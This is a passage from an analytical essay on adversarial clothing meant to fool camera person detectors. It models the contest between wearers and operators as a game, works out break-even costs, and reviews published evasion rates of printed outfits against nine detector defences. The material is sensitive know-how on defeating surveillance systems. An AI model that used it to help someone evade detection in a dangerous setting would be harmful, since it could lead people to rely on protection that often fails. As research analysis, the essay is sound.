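This is a Stackelberg leader's problem, although the spammers have announced nothing and may not think of themselves as leading. They lead because they cannot change their messages for a week, while the filter can be updated sooner.

Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker "proactive" if it updates more slowly than the agents and "reactive" if it updates faster. Their main theorem is that play approaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the leader's best commitment together with the follower's best response to it. The decision-maker is the leader if it is proactive, and the agents are the leaders if it is reactive. Gilmer and colleagues used the same words for a different distinction, whether a defence anticipates attacks.

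Some ride-sharing drivers move first against the pricing software. They log off together, wait for it to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on. They can plan around its response because it updates so quickly.

The theorem requires the agents to be no-regret learners, which means that in the long run their average loss is no worse than the best single choice would have given them. It also requires a large difference in speed, since the proofs let $\tau$ grow without limit. With a proactive decision-maker, and under some further assumptions, the total excess loss over $N$ epochs grows no faster than $N^{3/4}$. The bound on the average excess per epoch therefore shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, so making it ten times tighter takes 10,000 times as many epochs. The simulations ran for 50,000 epochs.

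If an epoch is the life of a shirt, no contest over clothing will last thousands of rounds. Wearers would also learn slowly, because they seldom find out whether a camera missed them. But a designer with a copy of the detector, or a similar one, can test thousands of designs before printing one. The designer can then find a good response without playing all those rounds, and the useful part of the theory is its account of who responds to whom.

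### Why both sides may prefer the agents to lead

Zrnic and colleagues also found that letting the agents lead can reduce the losses of both sides. Their simplest example is linear regression. The decision-maker predicts an outcome $y$ from a list of features $x_0$, where $y = x_0^\top\beta + \xi$ and $\xi$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The agents want a high prediction, and they can shift the features by a vector $\mu$ no longer than $B$. If the original features have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have variance one, the decision-maker's expected loss is

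$$L(\mu,\theta) = \tfrac12\sigma^2 + \tfrac12\|\theta-\beta\|^2 + \tfrac12(\mu^\top\theta)^2.$$

The first term is unavoidable noise, the second is the loss from using weights other than the true ones, and the third is the damage from manipulation.

Suppose the decision-maker leads. The agents face a fixed model, so more manipulation always gets them a higher score, and they use their whole budget $B$. Knowing this, the decision-maker shrinks the weights to $\beta/(1+B^2)$. The agents then gain $B\|\beta\|/(1+B^2)$ on average.

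If the agents lead instead, they can take the decision-maker's reaction into account. When they shift the features by a length $m$ in the direction of $\beta$, the decision-maker's best response is $\beta/(1+m^2)$, and the agents gain

$$\frac{m\|\beta\|}{1+m^2}.$$

The agents' gain is largest at $m = 1$. Manipulation beyond that point makes the model discount the features so heavily that their gain shrinks, so agents with a budget above 1 hold back. With $B = 2$ and $\|\beta\| = 1$, the agents gain 0.4 when they follow and 0.5 when they lead, while the decision-maker's loss beyond the noise falls from 0.4 to 0.25. With a budget of 1 or less, the order of moves makes no difference.

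They prove a similar ranking for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, in which neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations, both sides did strictly better with the agents leading if the agents had a large budget and positive cases were not too common. When 90% of cases were positive, or the budget was small, the difference disappeared in the long run.

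If costs are ignored, the contest over a patterned shirt is zero-sum, so the wearer never does worse by moving second. These examples do not show that a wearer should want to go first, because their agents are only partly opposed to the decision-maker. The agents want a high score and the decision-maker wants an accurate one, so excessive manipulation can hurt both.

The operator's cost of responding gives wearers some reason for restraint. Wearers who keep the operator's losses below the response threshold resemble agents who stop at $m = 1$, since in both cases going further triggers a response that leaves them worse off. This comparison is an inference. Zrnic and colleagues studied preferences over the order of play only for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler models than a person detector. They also assumed that agents' utility is linear, and they left the general conditions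 to future work.

### Is the slower side always the leader?

Later researchers have taken up the idea that either side can move first. *Understanding Model Selection For Learning In Strategic Environments* (2024) treats "learner leads" and "learner follows" as separate settings, and *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites Zrnic and colleagues for the claim that relative update speed can reverse the roles.

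*Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) challenges the common belief that the player who updates more slowly is in effect the leader. Its counterexample is the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which thing. Leading is an advantage in this game because the other player will go along with the leader's choice. But when two learning programs played it, the slower one ended up following and did worse, because it was still learning after the other had settled and could only adapt.

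The slow player in that experiment was undecided for a long time rather than committed to a choice. The pattern on cloth is fixed once it is printed. An operator's software is also fixed in practice if it hasn't been updated for two years and nobody is about to change it. But an operator who retrains continually in small steps may be slow without giving the evader anything fixed to respond to. For clothing, then, the first mover is better defined as the side whose choice will stay the same while the other side responds.

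A faster operator does not necessarily do better, either. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models institutions and users as populations whose strategies change over time, and finds that institutions that re-adapt faster are more likely to end up with the outcome they like least. Zrnic and colleagues had earlier found that a fast decision-maker can reduce the risk for both sides. Both results are hard to apply to a camera operator and someone hiding from the camera, because the models allow the two sides' interests to partly coincide, but they do show that the value of speed depends on the payoffs.

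Learning only from encounters may also be a handicap. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) compares players who learn about a game by playing it with players who learn from independent signals. It constructs games in which a player can learn successfully from repeated play but still can't reach its average Stackelberg value, a benchmark it could reach with independent signals. Designers who test patterns on a published detector at home have something like an independent signal, unlike wearers who learn only from whether they are stopped.

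### How much of a garment's life is protected

The theory of update speeds deals best with extreme cases, where one side is far faster than the other. A simple calculation covers the cases in between. Let $T$ now be the length of time that someone wears a garment and $D$ the response lag. Suppose the person starts wearing it on the day it first appears anywhere, wears it equally often throughout, and stays protected until the operator's updated detector reaches the cameras. The protected share of the garment's life is

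$$\frac{\min(D,T)}{T}.$$

The minimum is there because a garment can't be protected for longer than it is worn. This model is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature on update speeds, and the lags below are invented. For a garment worn for 24 months, or about 104 weeks, the shares are:

| Response lag | Protected share of 24 months | Designs needed for unbroken protection |
|---|---|---|
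| 1 week | 1% | 104 |
| 3 months | 12.5% | 8 |
| 18 months | 75% | 2 |
| 24 months or more | 100% | 1 |

So the same shirt, with the same evasion rate on its first day, can be nearly useless or good for most of its life. CV Dazzle's first look, with a lag of three to six years, would have been in the bottom row.

The last column assumes that the wearer switches to a new design whenever the operator catches up, and that each new design works against the detector in use at the time. The study of thirteen defences makes this plausible for software that an attacker can examine in full, but nobody has shown that a clothing designer could produce a working new design 104 times in a row.

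The ratio $T/D$ corresponds roughly to $\tau$ in the theory of update speeds, since it counts how many times the operator could respond during the life of one garment. At a lag of one week, the ratio is 104 and the wearer is clearly the leader. At a lag of 24 months or more, the operator doesn't respond within the garment's life, and the wearer has the follower's position throughout.

"Protected" is too strong a word for most real garments, which work in some frames and not in others. If the evasion rate is $e_0$ before the response and $e_1$ after it, the average over the garment's life is

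$$\bar e = e_1 + (e_0 - e_1)\,\frac{\min(D,T)}{T}.$$

If, for illustration, the clothing defeats detection 60% of the time before the operator updates and 10% afterward, its average success rate over two years is about 10.5% when the update takes one week and 47.5% when it takes 18 months. These figures apply only to live detection, because an operator who keeps the footage can later search the months when the wearer was protected.

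People who buy late do worse, because the lag has already started. Someone who buys $s$ months after the garment first appeared has a protected share of

$$\frac{\max(0,\min(D-s,T))}{T}.$$

At a lag of 18 months, a person who buys the shirt a year after its release gets six protected months out of 24, or 25%. Anyone who buys it after 18 months gets none.

### Buying just after an update

The result changes again if the operator updates on a schedule. Suppose that each update defeats every design that has appeared by then, and that the evader buys a new design made to work against the detector now in the cameras. The protected period then lasts until the next update. A purchase right after an update gives the evader the whole interval, while a purchase at a random moment gives half of it on average, if the garment outlasts the interval. These are the shares for 24 months of wear:

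| Time between updates | Bought right after an update | Bought at a random time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 12.5% |
| 18 months | 75% | 37.5% |
| 36 months | 100% | 67% |
| No further updates | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the operator has installed a camera and stopped updating its software. The operator will make no further moves, so a garment that works on its first day will go on working. This is the most favourable case for the wearer, because the wearer doesn't need to keep the design secret or replace the garment with a new one.

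Elsewhere in the table, good timing helps a lot but is hard to arrange. The buyer has to know when the last update was, and the operator has no reason to publish the date. The designer then needs time to test a pattern against the new detector and get it printed. If that takes three months of an 18-month interval, the protected share falls from 75% to 62.5%. Someone who buys an old design after the update gains nothing from the timing, since the new detector may already defeat it.

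A garment that appears shortly before an update may still work after it, however, because the vendor has to stop collecting training images some time before release. If updates come every 18 months and collection stops two months before each one, a shirt that first appears one month before a release misses the cut-off and may last for another 19 months, or 79% of its life. It would fail earlier if the new software happened to detect its wearer without having been trained to.

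### An operator who starts to hurry

All of these calculations treat the operator's speed as given, but in Zrnic and colleagues' model the decision-maker chooses whether to update faster or slower than the agents, whose timescale is fixed. They consider this ability typical of online platforms with plenty of data and computing capacity. If a camera operator has the same choice, an 18-month lag may mean only that nobody has yet had a reason to respond sooner.

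They also consider what happens if both sides can choose their speed. If both want to lead, each may try to update more slowly than the other, which could prevent any interaction. In the clothing contest, both sides would probably want to be quick instead, because following is the better position when interests are opposed. But the wearer can respond only by replacing the garment.

Their model assumes that the decision-maker knows how quickly the agents are adapting, which is doubtful for cameras. Large technology companies can monitor their data for such changes, but a missed detection doesn't alert the camera operator, who may remain slow to update simply because nothing seems wrong. A robbery by someone in a patterned shirt could make the operator start updating faster immediately.

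Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator normally takes 18 months to respond. In the garment's fourth month, someone wearing it commits a robbery, and the vendor updates the cameras a month later. The protected share is then 5 months out of 24, or 21%, rather than the 75% the buyer could have expected from the operator's record. The next design may do even worse, because the vendor now knows what to look for and has a procedure for dealing with it.

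## The view that a garment is worth its cost even if it fails

Someone who expects a shirt to stop working within a year may still have a good reason to buy it. It may work for long enough to justify its price, or the buyer may want it for something besides evasion, such as visibly protesting surveillance. Designers of these clothes often give the second reason, which doesn't depend on what the camera operator does.

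### What the wearer pays

In July 2026 the Leipzig brand Urban Privacy sold T-shirts from €35, sweatshirts from €59 and hoodies from €65, according to Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*. The Italian brand Cap_able charged at least €560 for a knitted crop top and €620 for a hoodie. Low Profile, another maker, lists a hoodie at $72. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* covers items from an $8 medical mask to a $770 Cap_able garment.

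Digital Trends takes the lower prices as a sign that the idea is reaching ordinary buyers. But the cheap and expensive garments work differently. Urban Privacy covers its cloth with fake faces to confuse face-detection software, whereas Cap_able computes its patterns to make YOLO detectors classify the wearer as an animal or an object instead of a person. Cap_able's knitwear doesn't seem to have become cheaper either, since The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* earlier priced it at $300 to $500.

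Cap_able's attempt at a cheaper product is a printed T-shirt. Its earlier patterns had to be knitted to work. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that the company offered the first 100 shirts in July 2025 and that YOLO labelled the shirt an orange with up to 75% confidence.

Part of a garment's price pays for finding its pattern. Simon Weckert explains in Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that a designer can't do this by eye, because people have no intuition for what a machine will miss. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, told Cone Magazine that changing the design takes a lot of computing power, time and money. No maker seems to have published how much this costs.

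If computing and testing a design costs $F$, each copy costs $m$ to make, and the maker sells $n$ copies, the price has to be at least

$$m + \frac{F}{n}.$$

Suppose $F$ is €10,000 and $m$ is €25. A maker who sells 100 copies has to charge €125, and one who sells 1,000 has to charge €35. A short response lag can therefore hurt buyers in two ways: the garment protects them for less time, and the maker has less time to sell enough copies to bring the price down. People who buy for the message may keep buying after the design has stopped working, which spreads $F$ over more copies.

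Anti-surveillance clothing may also be uncomfortable and attract attention. In *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts*, Adversarial Apparel advertises its shirts as suited to heat and movement, but nobody appears to have measured how hot or uncomfortable any of these garments are. The attention they attract is easier to predict. A writer for the Mozilla Foundation thought a Cap_able prototype looked as if a box of paints had exploded on a soccer jersey, and expected it to draw looks in public.

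Attention from the police is more serious. Cone Magazine recounts how a man in London covered his face to avoid live face-recognition cameras in January 2019, and officers surrounded and fined him. Didero wanted protection that was legal. A patterned sweater leaves the face uncovered, though it may still make an officer curious.

### How many outings it takes

The burden $c(x)$ in the evader's payoff combined the price with the cost of wearing the garment. To find out when a purchase pays for itself, it helps to separate them. Let $c$ now be the price alone, $s$ the cost of wearing the garment on one outing, and $b$ the benefit of an outing on which the cameras miss the wearer. With evasion rate $e$, the wearer gains $eb - s$ on an average outing. After $N$ outings the total is

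$$N(eb - s) - c.$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even number of outings,

$$N = \frac{c}{eb - s},$$

provided that $eb$ is greater than $s$. Otherwise each outing adds nothing or adds a loss, and the wearer never recovers the price.

In this example, the owner of the €65 hoodie values each evaded outing at €2 and would pay €0.50 per outing to avoid the discomfort and stares of wearing it. Those two values are hypothetical, but the price is real. The evasion rates below include 65% and 5%, both within the range researchers have measured for printed patterns, though not for this hoodie.

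| Evasion rate | Gain per outing | Outings needed to recover €65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −€0.40 | Never |
| 25% | €0 | Never |
| 30% | €0.10 | 650 |
| 45% | €0.40 | 163 |
| 65% | €0.80 | 82 |
| 100% | €1.50 | 44 |

At 65%, someone who wears the hoodie twice a week needs 41 weeks to recover the price, so the camera operator must take more than about nine months to respond for the wearer to break even. At the same rate, the €620 Cap_able hoodie would take 775 outings, or more than seven years.

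The number of outings needed to break even is very sensitive to the evasion rate near $e = s/b$, which is 25% here. A garment that evades detection 30% of the time needs eight times as many outings as one that evades it 65% of the time. An evader who doesn't know the rate to within a few percentage points can't tell whether the hoodie will ever pay for itself.

The hoodie compares better if its owner needed one anyway. If a plain hoodie would have cost €40, the anti-surveillance design adds only €25 to the price, and 32 outings at 65% are enough.

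Using $e$ in this way also assumes that partial evasion has proportional value, so that evading detection in 65% of frames is worth 65% as much as evading it in all of them. That may be reasonable for someone who dislikes being tracked and values every gap in the record, but it greatly overstates the value of partial evasion for anyone who has to avoid detection in every frame.

### Money already spent

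Kate Rose, who designs anti-surveillance shirts, told Digital Trends in 2019 that they might not work in a couple of years. If an update cut the hoodie's evasion rate from 65% to 5%, its owner would from then on lose €0.40 each time they wore it instead of something else.

The €65 should not affect the decision to keep wearing the hoodie. It is a sunk cost, meaning money that cannot be recovered, and it cancels out of the comparison because the owner has paid it whichever garment they put on. After the purchase, only $eb - s$ matters. If the owner could sell the hoodie second-hand for €20, that €20 does count, because it is still recoverable.

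Owners often find it hard to put away a hoodie that no longer fools cameras, because that means admitting the purchase was a loss. Wearing it lets them feel they are still getting something for their money. They seldom learn whether a camera missed them, so they can keep wearing it without noticing that the design has stopped working.

With a lag of three months and two outings a week, the owner gets 26 useful outings, worth €20.80. If the owner then stops wearing the hoodie, the loss on the purchase is €44.20. If the owner keeps wearing it for the rest of two years, another 182 outings lose €72.80, bringing the total loss to €117, well above the price.

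Not everyone who keeps wearing an old design is making this mistake. Let $q$ be the probability that the design's evasion rate is still 65% rather than 5%. The expected evasion rate is $0.05 + 0.6q$, which exceeds the necessary 25% when $q$ is above one third. An owner who thinks there is an even chance that the cameras are running old software should therefore wear the hoodie. But having paid for it gives them a motive to overestimate that chance.

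### The designers' case

Evasion has been the only benefit considered so far. In Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026), however, Didero says that Cap_able's goal is not necessarily to block the technology but to stop society from adopting it uncritically and without regulation. Cameras that analyse faces and bodies blend into the street, and people seldom know when one is collecting their data. A garment that looks like a glitch gets people talking about the system, so Didero values even "imperfect forms of resistance".

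Her argument starts from consent. Someone who visits a website can refuse cookies, she told Cone Magazine, whereas someone walking down a street may not know there's a camera. She became interested in 2019, when she heard that residents of a Brooklyn apartment complex were fighting their landlords' plan to install face recognition. On this view, the garment expresses refusal where there is no way to opt out, and other people can see that refusal even if the garment doesn't defeat the software.

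Daniel Preuß, co-founder of Urban Privacy, also thinks a design can be valuable without offering complete security because it spreads public discussion. ShinyShiny's *Rise of 'AI camouflage'* (2026) takes his view from *Guardian* interviews with him and other designers. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, focuses more on the wearer. According to The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, he sees the clothes as practical protection that is also fashionable and fun, and as a public statement that many people agree with.

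Tidball also expects that effective garments could become a political problem and that governments might ban them. A ban would add a legal risk to $s$ for anyone who wanted to pass unnoticed. For some protesters, though, a fine might make their point better than the garment alone.

It is harder to say whether the clothes change anything. They have produced newspaper articles, but lack of public concern may not be the main obstacle to regulation. ShinyShiny cites polling in which nearly 60% of people already saw face recognition as a step towards a surveillance society. The Mozilla Foundation reports a similar criticism, that these clothes do more to raise awareness than to change the status quo. Didero could reply that worry has more effect when people display it in the street than when they express it to a pollster. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

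A shirt with a slogan would also express dissent, probably for less money. A patterned shirt has an advantage only if people are more interested in clothing that interferes with cameras than in clothing with a slogan against them. That interest depends at least partly on the belief that the pattern works.

### What the tests support

Jennifer Bell, a senior lecturer at the Nottingham School of Art & Design, told *The Guardian* that "none of these products are tried and tested" and that many surveillance systems can cope with a little resistance. According to Digital Trends, her complaint is that the products lack independent tests in real conditions. A page at the university HTWK Leipzig describes Urban Privacy's first prototypes as successfully tested in practice, but that doesn't answer her objection about independence. Cap_able also tests its own garments, using YOLO.

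The Mozilla Foundation's review comes closest to what Bell asks for. It appeared in a product section that the foundation describes as independent of technology companies, advertisers and affiliate marketing. The reviewer, a former technology reporter for *The Guardian*, set up an Imou home security camera to alert her phone whenever it detected a human. She walked in front of it in ordinary clothes and then in each product.

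All the garments from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo, a seller on Etsy, got her past the camera without an alert. Reflectacles, glasses that block or reflect infrared light, didn't prevent the alert, but they stopped her iPhone from recognising her face. They also stopped the face login on a colleague's Windows computer from recognising him.

She then tried a second program, which used a model trained with Google's Teachable Machine to find the pose of a human body. The garments that had easily evaded the first system failed against this one, which fits the laboratory finding that a pattern's success depends heavily on the type of software.

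The review is useful evidence that some cheap garments can defeat at least one product that people buy, but weak evidence of how often they do. The reviewer reports only a pass or a failure, with no evasion rate or series of trials at different distances and in different light. A home camera is also a poor stand-in for a police system. Bell is right that nobody knows how these products would perform on a street, but "none" is slightly too strong if a small independent test counts.

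In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier worries that the clothes are mostly security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. He adds that even a good test result doesn't guarantee that the clothes will work against the next version of the software.

Bell and the designers disagree less than this suggests. In remarks Schneier quotes, she also calls fashion a visible sign of resistance, even when the designs don't work perfectly. Her objection is about how often the designs evade surveillance, and the designers' best argument holds even if that rate is low.

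Makers can't rely on that argument alone, because they also sell protection. Federica Busani, who founded Cap_able with Didero, told STIRworld that customers buy "a protection" along with the message. *CAPABLE*, an academic paper on the project, also describes a product meant both to raise awareness and to protect people. A customer who paid €620 for both and received only the message has some reason to complain.

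### Adding the message to the payoff

Let $g$ be the value to the wearer of making the statement on one outing, whether or not the cameras miss them. The break-even number becomes

$$N = \frac{c}{eb + g - s}.$$

If $g$ is €1, again an invented figure, the €65 hoodie pays for itself after 37 outings at an evasion rate of 65%. At 5% it takes 109 outings, whereas without $g$ it would never pay for itself. The hoodie is worth wearing at 5% if $g$ is above €0.40, and even if it never fools a camera if $g$ is above €0.50.

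Attention can now count as a benefit as well as a drawback. A loud print draws stares, which raise $s$ for someone who wants to be left alone but can be a protester's main reason for buying it.

In the game against the operator, the message adds a term $G(x)$ to the evader's payoff:

$$U_E(x,d) = v\,e(x,d) + G(x) - c(x).$$

The new term depends on the design and not on the detector $d$, so no software update can remove it. The operator's payoff doesn't change, so neither does the operator's best response to any given design. But the evader may now choose a different design. If a bolder print gets more attention but has a lower evasion rate, someone who cares mainly about protest will accept the lower rate. A maker with many such customers has less reason to pay for computing a better pattern.

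$G(x)$ can also shrink because a garment's message becomes dated. In 2019, Digital Trends compared Rose's shirts with a hoodie calling for George W. Bush's impeachment, which had lost much of its relevance by then. If a garment's failure is widely publicised, people could come to see the garment as security theatre rather than a symbol of resistance.

The wearer gains less than the public benefit that the designers describe. If visible protest leads to stricter laws, everyone who dislikes surveillance benefits, including people who never bought a shirt. One more buyer hardly changes the chance of such laws. For an individual, $g$ is therefore mostly the satisfaction of speaking out and being seen to do so.

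### When detection is dangerous

By the break-even formula, the garment seems more worthwhile for people with a great deal to lose. If an evaded outing is worth €20 instead of €2, even a 5% evasion rate yields €0.50 per outing after wearing costs, and the hoodie pays for itself in 130 outings without any message. This holds only if the person would have made all those outings anyway, and a garment that people trust may change where they go.

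Consider someone deciding whether to attend a banned meeting. Suppose, in invented units, that attending is worth 5,000 to them and that detection would cost them 10,000. Here $e$ has to be the chance of getting through the whole event undetected. Ignoring the small costs of the garment, the expected payoff from attending is

$$5{,}000 + g - 10{,}000(1-e).$$

Without the garment, the wearer expects to be detected and left 5,000 worse off by attending, so they stay at home. If they believe the garment works 65% of the time, they expect to gain 1,500 by attending, so they go. If it actually works 5% of the time, their expected loss is 4,500, and a $g$ of 1 or even 100 barely changes that. When the garment fails, they lose far more than the price of a hoodie, and they would have been better off never owning it.

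The wearer's true chance of escaping detection may be lower still, because the published rates are per frame. If a detector misses the wearer in 65% of frames, the chance of escaping detection in ten independent frames is $0.65^{10}$, or about 1.3%. Successive frames are not independent, so the real figure would usually be higher, but it could still be far below 65%.

Didero names migrants and activists at demonstrations among the people most at risk from surveillance. She imagines people wearing the printed T-shirt at protests, and told Cone Magazine that reports of Hungary using face recognition against people at Budapest Pride put pressure and responsibility on Cap_able's work. According to the same article, cameras can still recognise someone in Cap_able's clothes when only the face is in the frame. The shirt may well be worth buying as a political statement for a demonstrator who risks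 nothing worse than an entry in a database, but someone who could be arrested needs to know how often it prevents recognition.

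## Does one printed garment beat the defences already available?

Anyone who could be arrested for being seen needs a garment that still works after the camera operator responds. The operator's quickest response is to install a published defence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed four outfits and filmed people wearing them to test nine such defences. Their results are a measured counterpart to the invented table with two designs and two detectors.

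### Nine defences and four outfits

Researchers had designed most of these defences for patches, which cover only part of the body. Zhang and colleagues suspected that size mattered, so they first tested a simulated patch against a defence called FNC. With a patch of the usual size, the detector's average precision was at least 53% with the defence and 37% without it. (Average precision measures how well a detector finds people without marking other things as people, and 100% is perfect.) When they made the patch one and a half times as wide and optimised it to beat FNC, the defence no longer helped. Few people would carry a board that big, but a patterned shirt and trousers can cover most of the body and look less odd.

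The nine defences are of four kinds.

| Kind | How it works | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the image | Masks, dims or repaints suspicious areas before the picture reaches the detector | LGS, IDBD, SAC, Jedi, NAPGuard |
| Filtering features | Limits unusually strong signals inside the network | FNC, APE |
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on deliberately misleading images | AT |
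| Defensive frame | Adds a computed frame to each picture to counteract the pattern | UDF |

The adversarially trained detector (AT) matters most. The researchers took it, already trained, from earlier work. Its makers had trained it to withstand faint changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 in any pixel, not to deal with clothing.

All nine defences protected the same detector, Faster R-CNN. Each outfit consisted of a shirt and trousers. The researchers computed one pattern against the undefended detector, one against AT and one against the detector with FNC. They computed a fourth, which they call the ensemble, against all three at once.

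Two people aged between 22 and 28 wore the outfits and turned in circles about four metres from a camera. The researchers took frames at even intervals, so that every viewing angle counted equally, and drew a rectangle by hand around the wearer in each one. A frame counted as a miss unless the detector drew a "person" rectangle that scored above 0.5 and shared with the hand-drawn one more than half the total area the two covered. A rectangle around the wearer's legs alone could therefore count as a miss, although it might still set off an alarm.

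### The best reply to each outfit

The table gives the evasion rates on film. The bottom row gives the rate after the operator's best reply to each outfit, and the last column gives the rate for the best outfit against each defence.

| Detector in the cameras | Outfit made against undefended detector | Outfit made against AT | Outfit made against FNC | Ensemble outfit | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
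| Undefended | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| AT | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% | 76.56% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 99.22% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% | 69.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% | 96.88% |
| Lowest in column | 5.47% | 46.88% | 7.81% | 64.84% | |

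The table omits SAC, NAPGuard and APE. The figures for SAC and NAPGuard are identical to the undefended detector's, and those for APE are within four points of the detector's. SAC and NAPGuard both work by detecting a patch, and presumably they detected none on a person whose whole outfit was patterned.

The outfit made against the undefended detector evades it in 96.09% of frames, but in only 5.47% once the operator switches to AT, as the pessimistic view predicts. The operator doesn't need to have seen the outfit, because AT existed before the outfit did.

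Older clothes fail in the same way. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on videos of two earlier outfits, both computed against undefended Faster R-CNN. Adversarial training raised average precision from 0.23% to 99.01% for one outfit and from 5.94% to 100% for the other. The two studies share a lead author and took their adversarially trained models from the same earlier work, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, a ready-made model may already be able to defeat clothing sold with a pattern computed against an ordinary detector.

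The ensemble outfit does much better. AT is again the operator's best reply, but the outfit still evades it in 64.84% of frames. It does exactly as well against the undefended detector as the first outfit, which was made for that detector alone. It also does at least as well against every defence, so on these figures a wearer who can get the ensemble outfit has no reason to wear the first.

An outfit made against one defence can do much worse against another. The outfit made against AT evades it in 76.56% of frames, the highest rate of any outfit against AT, but evades FNC in only 46.88%. The outfit made against FNC evades FNC in almost every frame but rarely evades AT.

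### Three orders of play

The solution below is calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures, though they don't analyse their results as a game. It assumes that the operator runs one defence at a time and can switch between defences without penalty.

If the evader commits first and the operator sees the outfit, the evader does best with the ensemble outfit, because its lowest rate, 64.84%, is higher than the lowest rate of any other outfit.

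If the operator commits to a defence first, the evader picks the outfit with the highest rate in that defence's row. AT was the best reply to three of the four outfits, but it is a poor choice here because the evader can wear the outfit made against it and get 76.56%. The operator does best with IDBD, because no outfit gets more than 69.53% against it.

If both sides choose at random and keep the draw secret, only two outfits and two defences matter. Let $q$ be the probability that the evader wears the ensemble outfit, with the outfit made against AT as the alternative. The evasion rates, in per cent, are then

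$$\text{against AT:}\quad 64.84q + 76.56(1-q) = 76.56 - 11.72q$$

$$\text{against IDBD:}\quad 69.53q + 50.78(1-q) = 50.78 + 18.75q.$$

The evader wants the lower of these two rates to be as high as possible. This happens when the rates are equal, at $q \approx 0.85$, where both are about 66.6% and every other defence gives a higher rate.

The same method gives the operator's probability $p$ of running AT rather than IDBD. The rate is $69.53 - 4.69p$ for the ensemble outfit and $50.78 + 25.78p$ for the one made against AT. They are equal at $p \approx 0.62$, again at about 66.6%. The other two outfits would reach only about 13% and 26% against this mixture, so the evader has no reason to wear them.

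| Order of play | Evader's choice | Operator's choice | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evader commits first | Ensemble outfit | AT | 64.84% |
| Both randomise in secret | Ensemble 85%, outfit made against AT 15% | AT 62%, IDBD 38% | 66.6% |
| Operator commits first | Ensemble outfit | IDBD | 69.53% |

The wearer loses less than five percentage points by going first here, compared with eighty in the invented two-by-two example, where each design had a detector that defeated it. No defence listed here defeats the ensemble outfit, so the operator gains little from knowing about it. Keeping the choice of outfit secret and randomising would gain the wearer less than two points, too little to justify owning a second outfit.

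Without the ensemble outfit, the order of moves would matter more. The evader would get 46.88% by going first, about 52.7% if both sides randomised and 56.25% by going second. Adding the ensemble outfit raised the evader's guaranteed rate by 18 points, far more than secrecy or going second could have added with the other three designs.

A fixed design can beat at least some defences if its designer allowed for some of them in advance. The ensemble pattern also did well against seven defences that its designers left out when they computed it.

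### How firm is the 64.84%?

The rates are less exact than two decimal places suggest. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which implies that each came from about 128 frames. The difference between 64.84% and 69.53% is then six frames. A rate near 65% would have a standard error of about four points even if the frames were independent, which neighbouring frames of the same two people are not. Repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order of AT and IDBD. The drop from 96.09% to 5.47% is much too large for chance to explain.

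The rates are also averages over a full turn, but few cameras film people from every angle. The outfit evaded every defence in more than 80% of frames from the front and was weakest from the side, where less of the pattern shows. A camera at the end of a corridor might therefore detect the wearer less often than the table suggests, while one that films people walking past would probably detect them more often.

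The ensemble outfit's evasion rate fell against every defence except AT and Jedi when the wearers turned in circles farther from the camera. AT is worse at detecting small figures, so the operator's best response at four metres may be a poor one at longer distances. Zhang and colleagues report that evasion stayed above 20% against every defence at every distance they tried, a much weaker guarantee than 64.84%.

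A more recent design also lost much of its effect with distance. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, computed a camouflage pattern whose evasion rate in simulation fell from 95.9% at three metres to 60.8% at nine. Over the same range, the rate for a random, unoptimised camouflage pattern rose from 16.8% to 32.2%. The computed pattern's advantage over random camouflage shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. The simulation may exaggerate how well random camouflage works, though, since ordinary camouflage had almost no effect when the researchers filmed it.

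Simulation can also mislead an operator about which defence to install. In the digital version of the 2025 experiment, Jedi had the highest average precision against the ensemble pattern, at 17.24%, while IDBD had one of the lowest, at 0.76%. On film, Jedi missed the wearer in 87.50% of frames and IDBD in 69.53%. An operator who relied on the simulated figures would have picked Jedi, although AT and IDBD both did much better on real cloth.

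### Replies that the table leaves out

A new outfit in the table can only raise the rate that the evader can guarantee by going first, and a new defence can only lower it. The 64.84% therefore applies only to the nine defences tested. They are academic methods on an academic detector, and a vendor's own software might do better or worse. Nobody had trained any of them on these outfits, though an operator with footage of the garment could.

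Six months later, in 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a defence that splits a picture into coarse and fine detail, looks for areas where the contrast is unusually strong at any of these scales, and blurs them. An adversarially trained detector then analyses the result. The two parts complement each other because adversarial training deals with the kind of pattern that is faint enough to escape the blurring.

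In simulated tests against two types of clothing pattern computed to beat it, the method achieved average precision of 70.08% and 54.64%, compared with 29.08% and 39.59% for adversarial training alone. This is a large improvement, but a detector with a score of 55% still misses many people. The full method also takes two and a half times as long per picture. Nobody appears to have tried it on the ensemble outfit, so it is unknown whether that outfit's guarantee is still 64.84%.

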